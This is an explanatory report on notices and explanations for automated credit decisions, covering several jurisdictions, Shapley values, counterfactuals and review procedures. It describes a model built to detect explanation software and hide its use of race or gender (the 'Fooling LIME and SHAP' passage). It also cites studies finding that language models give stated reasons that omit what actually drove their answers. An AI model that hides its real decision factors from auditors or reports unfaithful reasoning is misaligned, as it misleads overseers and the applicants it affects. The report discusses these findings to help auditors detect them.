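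As Morrison Foerster (2026) defines it, an adverse outcome includes a refusal, and also an offer on materially worse terms than similar customers receive, if those terms are likely to put the product out of reach. If Calder Bank approved a Colorado applicant at 29% interest while people with similar finances paid 12%, its system would record an approval, but the bank might still owe the applicant an outcome notice. A service that sends these notices only for decisions recorded as "refused" would miss this case.

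A mistake in a standard letter could be expensive because each consumer affected counts as a separate violation. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, so a defective letter to 500 people could in theory bring penalties of up to $10 million. ZwillGen notes that the 60-day period to fix a curable problem does not apply to knowing or repeated violations.

The UK draft guidance is stricter about content. The ICO wants organisations to explain the actual outcome and which aspects of the person's case influenced it, and repeating the privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, it suggests that people might need to know what data the organisation processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The organisation should also disclose whether it used profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits or behaviour, and whether data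 from another organisation influenced the result.

These details let Palmer decide whether to object, and on what grounds. If the bank told her only that she did not meet its lending criteria, she would not know whether to check her credit report, send her accounts or give up. The ICO says the organisation should use the same message to explain how to challenge the decision.

The UK duty covers all significant automated decisions, including favourable ones. Calder Bank therefore also owes information to the 9,000 applicants it approves each month, out of 15,000. A few lines would probably be enough for most of them, but someone who received a smaller loan than they asked for will want more.

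### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European case on explanations began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the woman, called CK in the court papers, asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret.

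An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had complied. CK went back to court, where an expert advised that she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's answer.

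There was good reason to want a check, because Dun & Bradstreet may have explained a calculation that played no part in the refusal. The score it had shown CK suggested very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what CK was entitled to be told. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the judges found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. An organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. If CK's two profiles differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain why.

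An organisation does not meet this duty by handing over the algorithm. The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to let someone give their view of a decision and contest it. Few people could do that with a complex formula or a description of every step in the process, and neither is concise and intelligible, as the GDPR requires. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and having a complicated system does not excuse the organisation from this duty.

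The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for another year. The judges left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be clear enough, so the suggestion is not a general rule. They did not forbid a company to supply the formula as well.

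CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct, so anyone answering a request like hers should send the data as well as the explanation. With only the explanation, she could learn that her address counted against her without discovering that the firm had the wrong address.

Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to disclose. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

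Calder Bank would need its software supplier to agree in advance that the bank could show the scoring method to a regulator. If the contract prohibited this, the bank could not follow the court's procedure in any EU country where it lent. Like the SCHUFA judgment, this one does not bind UK courts.

Someone in CK's position still usually has to take a simple explanation on trust, because only a regulator or judge can compare it with the real calculation. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Very few people would persist that long over a phone contract. If the organisation has kept a record of the decision, an internal reviewer can check the explanation against it much more quickly.

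### The Dutch draft guidelines on explanation

The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines in April 2026 with practical instructions for applying this right. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes how they distinguish general from specific explanations. The general explanation covers the decision process as a whole, including all the categories of personal data the organisation might process and the overall weight of each factor. Organisations should give it unprompted, usually before the decision.

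Organisations should provide a specific explanation of a person's result on request. It includes the data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relate to the outcome. Palmer would receive her score of 542 and the points that produced it, as well as the main reasons.

The Dutch draft therefore goes further than the ICO on what people should be told, but the ICO wants information about the individual decision sent without a request. Calder Bank could satisfy both by sending every refused applicant the main reasons and keeping the points and weights one click away. The Dutch authority recommends this kind of layering, with the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data in the first layer and the detailed personal explanation in the second.

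The authority also wants organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear. If the bank tells Palmer "we used a report from a credit bureau" instead of "we may use information from third parties", she has something to check. This is easy in an outcome notice, because the bank knows what it used, but harder in a pre-use notice. A single notice for loans, cards and mortgages will be full of "may", because each product uses different data, so the bank needs a separate notice for each.

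An organisation that withholds part of an explanation to protect a trade secret, or to stop people gaming the system, must identify a concrete risk. A general worry about fraud, for example, is not enough. The organisation must also tell the person that the explanation is incomplete and why. If Calder Bank froze an account over suspected card fraud, it might name the payments that concerned it but withhold the rule that picked them out, because fraudsters could use the rule to avoid detection.

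### Spain's rules for workers

Employees may be subject to the same software for years, so one notice at the start is not enough. Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October, addresses this. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers must inform each worker in writing that automated decision systems exist. If the systems feed into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain the systems' guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

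New employees must get this information before they start work. The employer must announce any relevant change as soon as possible, and no later than the day it takes effect. Existing staff can ask for the information, and the employer then has 30 working days to supply it. The government's announcement, *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026), gives the period only as "30 days". An employer who replies within 30 calendar days will meet the deadline on either reading.

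Employers can provide some of the other information the decree requires by referring to a law or collective agreement, but they cannot do this for the information about algorithms. The decree also has the strictest rules on format. The worker must be able to open, store and print the document, and the employer must keep proof that it sent the document or that the worker received it. The ministry adds that the format must suit workers with disabilities.

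The government toughened the algorithm clause late in the process. Its March draft, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), would have required employers to disclose only that such systems existed and which working conditions they affected. The final version may be open to challenge. El Derecho's *Nuevas obligaciones de información laboral* (2026) questions how far a regulation can go when its parent statute authorises only rules on the "terms and time limits" of the information, and gives the algorithm clause as the best example.

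A 2021 decree-law had already entitled works councils, which represent employees, to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). A council may be better placed than a single employee to notice that a shift-planning system treats part-timers badly, but it cannot check whether the system has recorded one person's availability correctly.

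### Assembling notices from blocks

Most of these notices draw on the same facts, so a shared service can write each piece of text once and combine the pieces as needed. Common pieces describe the decision, the data and how to get in touch, while local ones cover rights and wording that apply only in one place.

| Notice | Trigger | Common blocks | Local blocks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy entry | New or changed entry in the decision register | Kinds of data and decisions | Australia: separate lists for software that decides and software that assists | Before the system makes its first decision |
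| Pre-use notice | Someone opens an application form | Purpose, data, output, human role | California: opt-out or appeal; Colorado: how to find out more | Before the software runs |
| Outcome notice | A decision record with a refusal, a withdrawal or worse terms | Decision, reasons, sources, contact details | UK: review and the right to contest; Colorado: correction and system details | At once; Colorado allows 30 days |
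| Fuller explanation | A request | Data used, weights, intermediate results | Netherlands: what the organisation withheld and why | Within one month in the UK, unless extended |
| Worker notice | A job offer, or a change to the system | Purpose, data, human role | Spain: criteria and operating rules | Before work starts; by the day a change takes effect |

Building letters from blocks of text helps mainly when the rules change. With five kinds of adverse decision, three jurisdictions and two languages, Calder Bank would otherwise need 30 complete letters. If Colorado's final rules required a new sentence about rights, staff would have to edit ten of them. With blocks, they would edit one Colorado block in two languages.

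The service cannot always choose the right local block from a home address alone. Colorado's act can protect someone who lives in another state but applies for an opportunity in Colorado. The decision register should therefore show where the job, home or service is, as well as where applicants live.

Deadlines are easier to meet if the decision triggers the notice. Palmer's notice went out less than eight minutes after she was refused, and there is little reason to use Colorado's full 30 days when the facts are already on file. System updates should trigger notices too, because the old pre-use notice becomes false as soon as a version that uses different data goes live. The service should have the power to delay the release until the new notice is ready, which would also meet Spain's deadline for changes.

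A sensible default is to write to people in the language they applied in. If the reasons for a decision come from a fixed list, a translator can check each one once, but nobody can check the translations in advance if a language model writes new reasons for every applicant.

The notice must be in a format the person can use and keep. A message that disappears when an app closes would not meet Spain's standard and would be useless to someone preparing a challenge. Some decisions also block the usual channel. For example, a customer whose account is frozen may be unable to log in, so the service should also send that notice by post or text message.

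To prove that it sent a notice, the service can store the exact text, the version of each block, the address, the time and any delivery failure under the decision's reference number. An email log shows that the bank sent Palmer's notice, but not that she read it. If the email bounces, the service should post a letter as well as recording the failure.

### Palmer's outcome notice

For Palmer, the common and UK blocks could produce this:

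> Dear Ms Palmer,
>
> On 12 October 2026 you applied for a personal loan of £9,000. We have refused your application (reference [number]).
>
> Our software made this decision, and no member of staff took part. It used information about you to estimate how likely you are to repay the loan, which is a form of profiling. You scored 542 and needed 600.
>
> These were the main reasons, starting with the one that counted most:
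>
> 1. [Reason, with the fact about you behind it]
> 2. [Reason, with the fact about you behind it]
>
> The information came from your application form and from a report by [credit bureau] covering [dates].
>
> This decision does not affect any account you already have with us.
>
> If you disagree, you can ask a person to look at your application again. That person can change the decision. Tell us what you think we got wrong, and send anything you want us to consider. You can also ask for a copy of the information we used and a fuller explanation. Reply to this message, call [number] or write to [address]. We will answer within one month. If we need longer, we will tell you why before the month ends.
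>
> You can have this letter in large print, Braille, audio or [languages].

The letter combines Palmer's rights to make representations, get human review and contest the decision because, as the ICO notes, people who challenge a decision may in practice use all three at once. A Colorado version would add her rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask for the software's name, version and developer.

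The bank should keep the score and give it alongside the pass mark. The score means little by itself, but the comparison shows Palmer how far short she fell. The score also gives a reviewer or adviser a figure to check against the decision record.

### Whether anyone reads them

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure mostly fails because people receive far too many notices to study them and often lack the knowledge to use what they read. On this view, each new notice makes people a little less likely to pay attention to the others, while the organisation can claim to have informed everyone.

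Evidence suggests that few people read general terms and policies. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

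These results count against privacy policies as a way of informing applicants, and probably against pre-use notices that look like more fine print. They are weaker evidence about outcome notices. A shopper opening a licence agreement wants to get past it and use the software, but Palmer has just been refused a loan and wants to know why. Her notice is also short, concerns only her and contains details she can recognise as right or wrong.

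That is a reason to expect better results, but it doesn't prove them. The ICO warns that incomplete or unclear information may lead people to request reviews they don't need, but gives no figures. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against its denials, but that estimate doesn't show whether the others misunderstood the letter, accepted the result or thought an appeal was hopeless. Even people who read carefully can misunderstand a decision. CK read what Dun & Bradstreet sent her, but it suggested the opposite of what had happened.

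The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is to send people less text, send it when they can use it, and test whether they do. Calder Bank could send two versions of its refusal letter to 3,000 applicants each, then phone a sample and ask why the bank refused them and how they could challenge the decision. The bank should count a letter as a failure if most people misunderstand it, even if it contains everything the law requires.

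The number of review requests would be a poor measure by itself. Suppose the old letter led to 90 requests and ten changed decisions, and the new one to 75 requests and 16 changed decisions. The new letter would have given reviewers 15 fewer cases and helped six more people, perhaps because applicants could tell whether they had grounds to object and knew what evidence to send. If instead requests fell to 75 and only five decisions changed, the letter might be discouraging people who should object.

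## How the reasons for an individual decision are worked out

Calder Bank's letter to Ruth Palmer has two blank lines for the main reasons the bank refused her. To fill them in, the bank has to work out which facts counted most against her. Lenders in the United States have had to do this since the 1970s, and the rules they follow are a useful starting point even for a British bank.

### The US duty to give specific reasons

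The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), as Congress amended it in 1976, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. A lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them (Federal Reserve, 2011). Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. They cannot tell applicants only that they missed the qualifying score (regulation text reproduced by BankersOnline). A lender would therefore break US law if its letter to Palmer gave only the explanation "you scored 542 and needed 600".

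The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must name a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

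Lenders can't simply pass on the credit bureau's explanation either. US credit scores come with a list of key factors that lowered them, but the score may be only one input to the lender's decision. The bureau could explain why Palmer's credit score was low, for example, but not how Calder Bank treats her years of self-employment.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind the duty. Lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know where they fell short can improve their position or correct errors. These purposes can call for different reasons, as some of the examples below show.

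### Which US guidance still stands

The CFPB published two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex software. In 2022, it confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons however complicated their algorithms are. In 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample checklist if that item didn't describe the real reason, as Compliance Alliance records. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

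| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B's rules on reasons | In force |
| Official interpretation of those rules | In force |
| Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 on algorithms and reasons | Withdrawn |
| CFPB examination report on advanced technology, January 2025 | Not on the CFPB's list of withdrawn guidance |
| Bank regulators' 1997 guidance on credit scoring and 2011 guidance on model risk | Rescinded in April 2026 |
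| Bank regulators' new guidance on model risk, April 2026 | Current, but not enforceable |
| Framework for examining banks' use of AI, November 2026 | Current, but not binding |

The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so withdrawing the guidance does not remove it. The CFPB also said its decision was "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Lawyers can still use the old documents in court to some extent, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to do so (NCLC, 2025).

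The CFPB changed Regulation B this year. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One of them ended the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October. Lenders must give reasons for a refusal whichever side wins.

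*Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), the closest surviving CFPB document on the subject, states that there is no "advanced technology" exception to consumer finance law. The CFPB expected lenders to test and validate their reasons rigorously, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025).

Bank supervisors offer less on explanations. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the OCC's current term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged but acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says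 OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. That is a reasonable criticism of the supervision, though banks that gave no reason would still break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

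### Points lost and the path to approval

With a points table like Calder Bank's, the simplest method is to subtract Palmer's score on each factor from the maximum for that factor. She lost 80 points on payment history, 50 on credit utilisation (the share of her card limits she has used), 18 on time with employer and 10 on loan-to-income. The bank therefore gives payment history as the first reason and utilisation as the second.

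If Palmer paid off her cards and applied again, she would still be refused, because full marks on utilisation would raise her score only to 592 and the pass mark is 600. If the credit bureau had wrongly recorded a missed payment on her file, correcting that one entry would add 70 points and take her past the pass mark.

| Change to Palmer's application | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks on loan-to-income | 552 | Refused |
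| Full marks on time with employer | 560 | Refused |
| Full marks on credit utilisation | 592 | Refused |
| Full marks on utilisation and loan-to-income | 602 | Approved |
| Correction of the missed payment | 612 | Approved |

A ranking of causes shows why Palmer scored 158 points below the maximum. She needs only 58 of those points to get the loan, and it doesn't matter which ones. Loan-to-income ranks last, but improving it and paying off her cards would together give her enough points, and she could improve it immediately by asking for a smaller loan. She can only wait for her time with employer to increase.

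The ranking also doesn't show how much depends on a single entry. "Payment history" could describe years of careless borrowing or one mistake by the bureau. Palmer can tell the difference only if the bank names the payments it counted, which is why each reason in her letter has a fact beside it.

### Comparing Palmer with other applicants

The CFPB's official interpretation describes two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Neither method uses the maximum points available for a factor. The lender can also use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either method.

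The choice can change the reasons. The averages in this table are invented:

| Factor | Palmer | Lost from maximum | Average just above pass mark | Palmer's shortfall against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 80 | 225 | 45 |
| Credit utilisation | 130 | 50 | 138 | 8 |
| Time with employer | 92 | 18 | 104 | 12 |
| Loan-to-income | 140 | 10 | 138 | −2 |
| **Total** | **542** | **158** | **605** | **63** |

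Payment history is still the first reason, but time with employer replaces utilisation as the second. People who only just pass also lose an average of 42 points on utilisation, so it does little to explain why they got loans and Palmer didn't. She does slightly better than they do on loan-to-income.

A US lender with these figures couldn't safely rank reasons by points lost from the maximum, unless the comparison with all applicants also put utilisation second. Calder Bank isn't subject to Regulation B and may prefer the simpler method, which Palmer can check by hand. The bank should at least know how often the two methods give different reasons. If they differed for a third of refused applicants, many of those applicants would be trying to fix the wrong problem.

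### Shapley values

Many lenders now use models that have no points table. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, adds up the results of many small decision trees. In such a model, high card use has no fixed number of points, because it might count heavily against someone with recent missed payments and barely at all against someone with a long, clean record.

Shapley values divide such a model's score among the factors. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort. To apply it to Palmer, the bank would choose a baseline, such as an applicant who just passed, then switch that applicant's facts to hers one at a time and record how far each switch moved the score. These movements depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

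For a factor j, the formula is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, |S| is the number of factors in group S, and the sum covers every group that leaves out factor j, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the model's score for someone with Palmer's values for the factors in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j, and the second is the effect on the score of adding j to S.

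The results always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. In a sample explanation from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, the baseline risk score is 0.3 and the applicant's is 0.68, so the factors' contributions total 0.38. The formula gives nothing new for a simple points table, because the "lost" and "shortfall" columns above already contain Palmer's Shapley values, measured as points below two different baselines.

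Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which factors interact. A model measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds, but either alone adds nothing. If those were the only two factors, they could be switched in two possible orders. Switching the credit history first adds 0, and switching it second adds 4, so the Shapley value of the credit history is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Utilisation's Shapley value is also 2.

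The same applicant has a past delinquency, which adds 3 whatever else is on file, and several recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting the utilisation figure alone would help this applicant more than correcting either of those. If the bureau had misreported utilisation, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

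Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would correct the ranking in this case but cause errors in others. For example, a model might add a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If an applicant has both, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute the penalty to neither. A lender could calculate both rankings and name the factors that rank high on either. In the four-factor example, the lender could name all of these factors within the CFPB's suggested limit.

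Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation. With four factors there are 16 combinations to score, but with 30 there are more than a billion, so software often estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Two factors with nearly equal values might then swap places when the bank runs the calculation again. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of a popular version of the method, treats consistent results as vital for refusal notices. Calder Bank could store the calculated values with the decision, so that nobody has to rely on a second calculation giving the same result.

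### How the baseline changes the answer

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for refusal notices, which the bank later tried to patent. Their worked example used a baseline applicant with favourable values, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the pass mark instead, because the notice should explain why this applicant was refused when others were approved. Their argument is persuasive for Palmer, who wants to know how to qualify and does not need to be an ideal customer. The Wells Fargo method also allows such a baseline.

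Even when an applicant is compared only with people who just passed, the choice of which people to include can change the main reason for the decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When the applicant was compared with people who had just passed despite more similar delinquencies, and who used an average of 27% of their credit, card borrowing contributed most.

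The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons. The broad sample is better for explaining why this person ranked below a typical successful applicant. The narrower sample is more useful to the applicant, who can't undo a delinquency but can learn how people with similar records got credit. Calder Bank should choose one baseline for its letters before it makes any decisions, and include the baseline's name and version in each decision record. Otherwise staff could choose whichever comparison gave the least awkward reason.

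### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the facts that would have altered the decision. For example, correcting Palmer's missed payment would have turned the refusal into an approval. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit profiles in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. Unlike a Shapley value, a counterfactual doesn't need a baseline applicant. Software can find a counterfactual without access to the model's internal workings, by submitting altered versions of the application until the result changes.

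Choosing among the possible changes is the hard part. Palmer could pay off her credit cards and borrow less, have an entry on her credit file corrected, or in principle do several other things. Programs often look for the smallest change, but there is no natural way to compare paying off £1,000 with waiting two years. The bank has to decide which changes are realistic, and it should exclude any that are insulting or impossible, such as being younger.

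It also has to keep related facts consistent. Card balance, credit limit and utilisation depend on one another, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat them as a single block. Changing only one would describe an applicant who couldn't exist. Palmer owes £2,340 against limits of £5,200, a utilisation of 45%. She could lower this to 30% by repaying £780 or by getting her limits raised to £7,800. The scorecard may give both the same points, though only repayment reduces her debt.

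A counterfactual holds only for the version of the software that made the decision. If Palmer spent six months clearing her cards and Calder Bank meanwhile raised its pass mark to 620, her score of 602 would no longer be enough. The bank should tell her what would have changed October's decision, without promising that the same changes will be enough next spring. It could also honour the old pass mark for a few months, which would cost little and seems fair to someone who followed its advice.

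### Disagreement and manipulation

Researchers have devised tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model did. Shanklin and colleagues examined three of these tests and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Two tests can conflict, as they do for the model that applies a penalty for either of two bad factors. Suppose both factors are present but the refusal notice names only one. The sufficiency test keeps the named factor and removes everything else. The model still refuses, so the notice passes. The comprehensiveness test removes the named factor and keeps the rest. The model still refuses because of the other factor, so the notice fails.

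Shanklin and colleagues argue that each test of faithfulness depends on choices that its users must justify for their own purpose, but they don't conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. Their argument seems right, but it gives a lender some freedom to pick a test that makes its explanations look faithful. An auditor should ask why the lender chose that test and what the other tests showed.

A dishonest lender could build a model that deceives the explanation software. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this against two popular methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods submit many altered cases to a model, and these often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart, so their model could use race or gender to decide real cases and a harmless factor to decide the altered ones. The explanations often pointed to the harmless factor, including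 on a set of credit data.

Few banks are likely to build such a thing deliberately. Choosing a convenient baseline is easier to do and harder to prove, and it could hide discrimination in much the same way. An auditor would need access to the model and a sample of real applications to catch either. The auditor could then change only the applicant's gender, along with any obvious clues to it, and check whether the decision changes. This would be a more direct test than reading the bank's explanations.

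### Decisions made by language models

A large language model can give fluent, plausible reasons for a decision even when they are not what led to it. If asked why it rejected Palmer, it might write that her card debts were high for her income, but the refusal may have had another cause.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether the reasons a model gives for an answer reflect what led to it. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasons.

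Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but still usually left out what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so greater detail did not indicate a more honest explanation.

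Developers have since replaced all these models, and the percentages may be quite different for a system that a bank buys today. The questions were also unlike loan applications. But the results are reason enough to check a model's stated reasons before copying them into a refusal letter. Skipping that check is particularly risky for a US lender, because the reasons it gives must match the factors it actually considered.

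US bank regulators offer little help with working out the reasons for an individual decision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide what controls they need.

The bank can test what changes the model's decisions. Suppose it ran Palmer's application through a language model 100 times and got 88 refusals. It then got 31 refusals with the missed payment removed, and 84 with only her card debts set to zero. The missed payment evidently mattered much more than the debts, whatever reasons the model gave. If changing her first name from "Ruth" to "Robert" cut the refusals from 88 to 71, the bank would have found a serious problem that the stated reasons had not revealed.

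Like any method that changes one thing at a time, these tests can miss factors that matter only in combination, and they can't show the effect of a fact that nobody thought to change. Running several hundred tests on every refusal might also be too expensive, though the bank could test each refusal that someone challenges and a random sample of the others.

### What a reviewer needs

Palmer needs a few true reasons, the facts behind them and some idea of what would have changed the result. The person reviewing her case needs to find out whether the decision was wrong, which an accurate explanation may not show. If the bureau recorded a missed payment that never happened, "payment history" still accurately explains why the software refused her. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that three researchers in Germany similarly concluded that the most popular explanation methods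 cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

The reviewer should therefore see the source of each important fact and how much of the score depends on it. The most useful fact for Palmer's reviewer is that 70 points depend on one entry in a bureau file, because this shows which document to check first. The reviewer also needs the factors in her favour, which don't need to be listed in a refusal letter. Her loan was modest for her income, and she scored slightly better on this measure than people who just passed.

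A reviewer with lending experience can also use a more technical measure. Sudjianto and Burakov's "conditional weight of evidence" estimates how much a fact adds to the risk of default once the lender knows everything else about the applicant. In their example, people with otherwise identical records have a 10% chance of default, and including this applicant's card borrowing raises it to 20%. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If this factor were close to 1 for Palmer's utilisation, her reviewer would have little reason to hold it against her, even though she lost 50 points for it. Sudjianto and Burakov say the measure can't supply the reasons for a refusal notice, because it describes the risk of default and not how the lender's model reached its score.

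Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to change a figure and see the new score. They can then test Palmer's objections, for example by checking whether counting her business accounts as proof of steady work would add enough points to matter. If the reviewer still refuses the loan but for a different reason, the bank must replace the reasons it gave her. Under a comparable rule in Regulation B, when an application passes a lender's software scoring stage and a person then rejects it, the reasons must come from what that person considered.

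## How a request for review is handled, step by step

Ruth Palmer replied to Calder Bank's letter on Monday 19 October 2026, a week after the bank refused her a loan. She said she had not missed the card payment the letter mentioned, attached a bank statement and a letter from the card company, and added that a seller was holding a van for her until 26 October.

Landau and colleagues call the ability to challenge a decision effectively "contestability". They argue that designers must plan for it from the moment they consider automating a decision, because no single feature can provide it. An invitation to ask for a review is worth little, for example, if nobody at the review desk can change the result on their screen. Calder Bank's procedure has ten steps:

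| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A call, letter, email or branch visit | Whoever hears from the customer | A dated case | Staff log it as general feedback |
| Identity check | Contact details, reference number | Intake team | Confirmed identity | The bank demands documents it doesn't need |
| Acknowledgement | The dated case | Intake team | A deadline and a named contact | The message goes to an inbox the customer can't open |
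| Suspension | The decision and its effects | Duty reviewer | Effects paused, eased or left in place | Nobody on duty has the power to pause them |
| Sorting | The request and any urgent dates | Caseworker | A priority and a suitable reviewer | The caseworker misses an urgent date |
| File | Decision record, originals, new evidence | Caseworker | A file in two parts | A summary replaces the documents |
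| Review | The file | Reviewer | A decision with reasons | The reviewer defers to the software |
| Reply | The reviewer's reasons | Reviewer | A letter | The letter ignores the customer's points |
| Correction | A proven error | Data team | Corrected data, a warning to the source | The next data update restores the error |
| Escalation | A continuing disagreement | Someone new to the case | A final answer and outside routes | The same reviewer looks again |

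### Receipt, identity and acknowledgement

The UK GDPR, published as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to "facilitate" these requests. Palmer shouldn't need to find a particular form or use the word "review". If she had asked a cashier "can somebody look at this again?", the cashier should have logged the request and the date. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest decisions, partly because it takes paperwork and time away from work. Accepting requests only through a web form would add to that difficulty.

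Some people will use a chatbot to write their request. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) says people increasingly use AI to ask for copies of their data, and explains how to apply the existing rules to such requests. The guidance doesn't cover requests for review, but it makes sense to apply the existing rules to those too, because a letter padded with irrelevant case law may still contain a true statement about a card payment.

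The bank can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. Palmer used the email address on her application and quoted the reference number, so the bank had little reason to ask for a passport. It would need more care with a request from an unknown address, because the reply will contain financial details, but a caseworker could start gathering the file while waiting for proof. People locked out of their accounts need a way to prove their identity without logging in.

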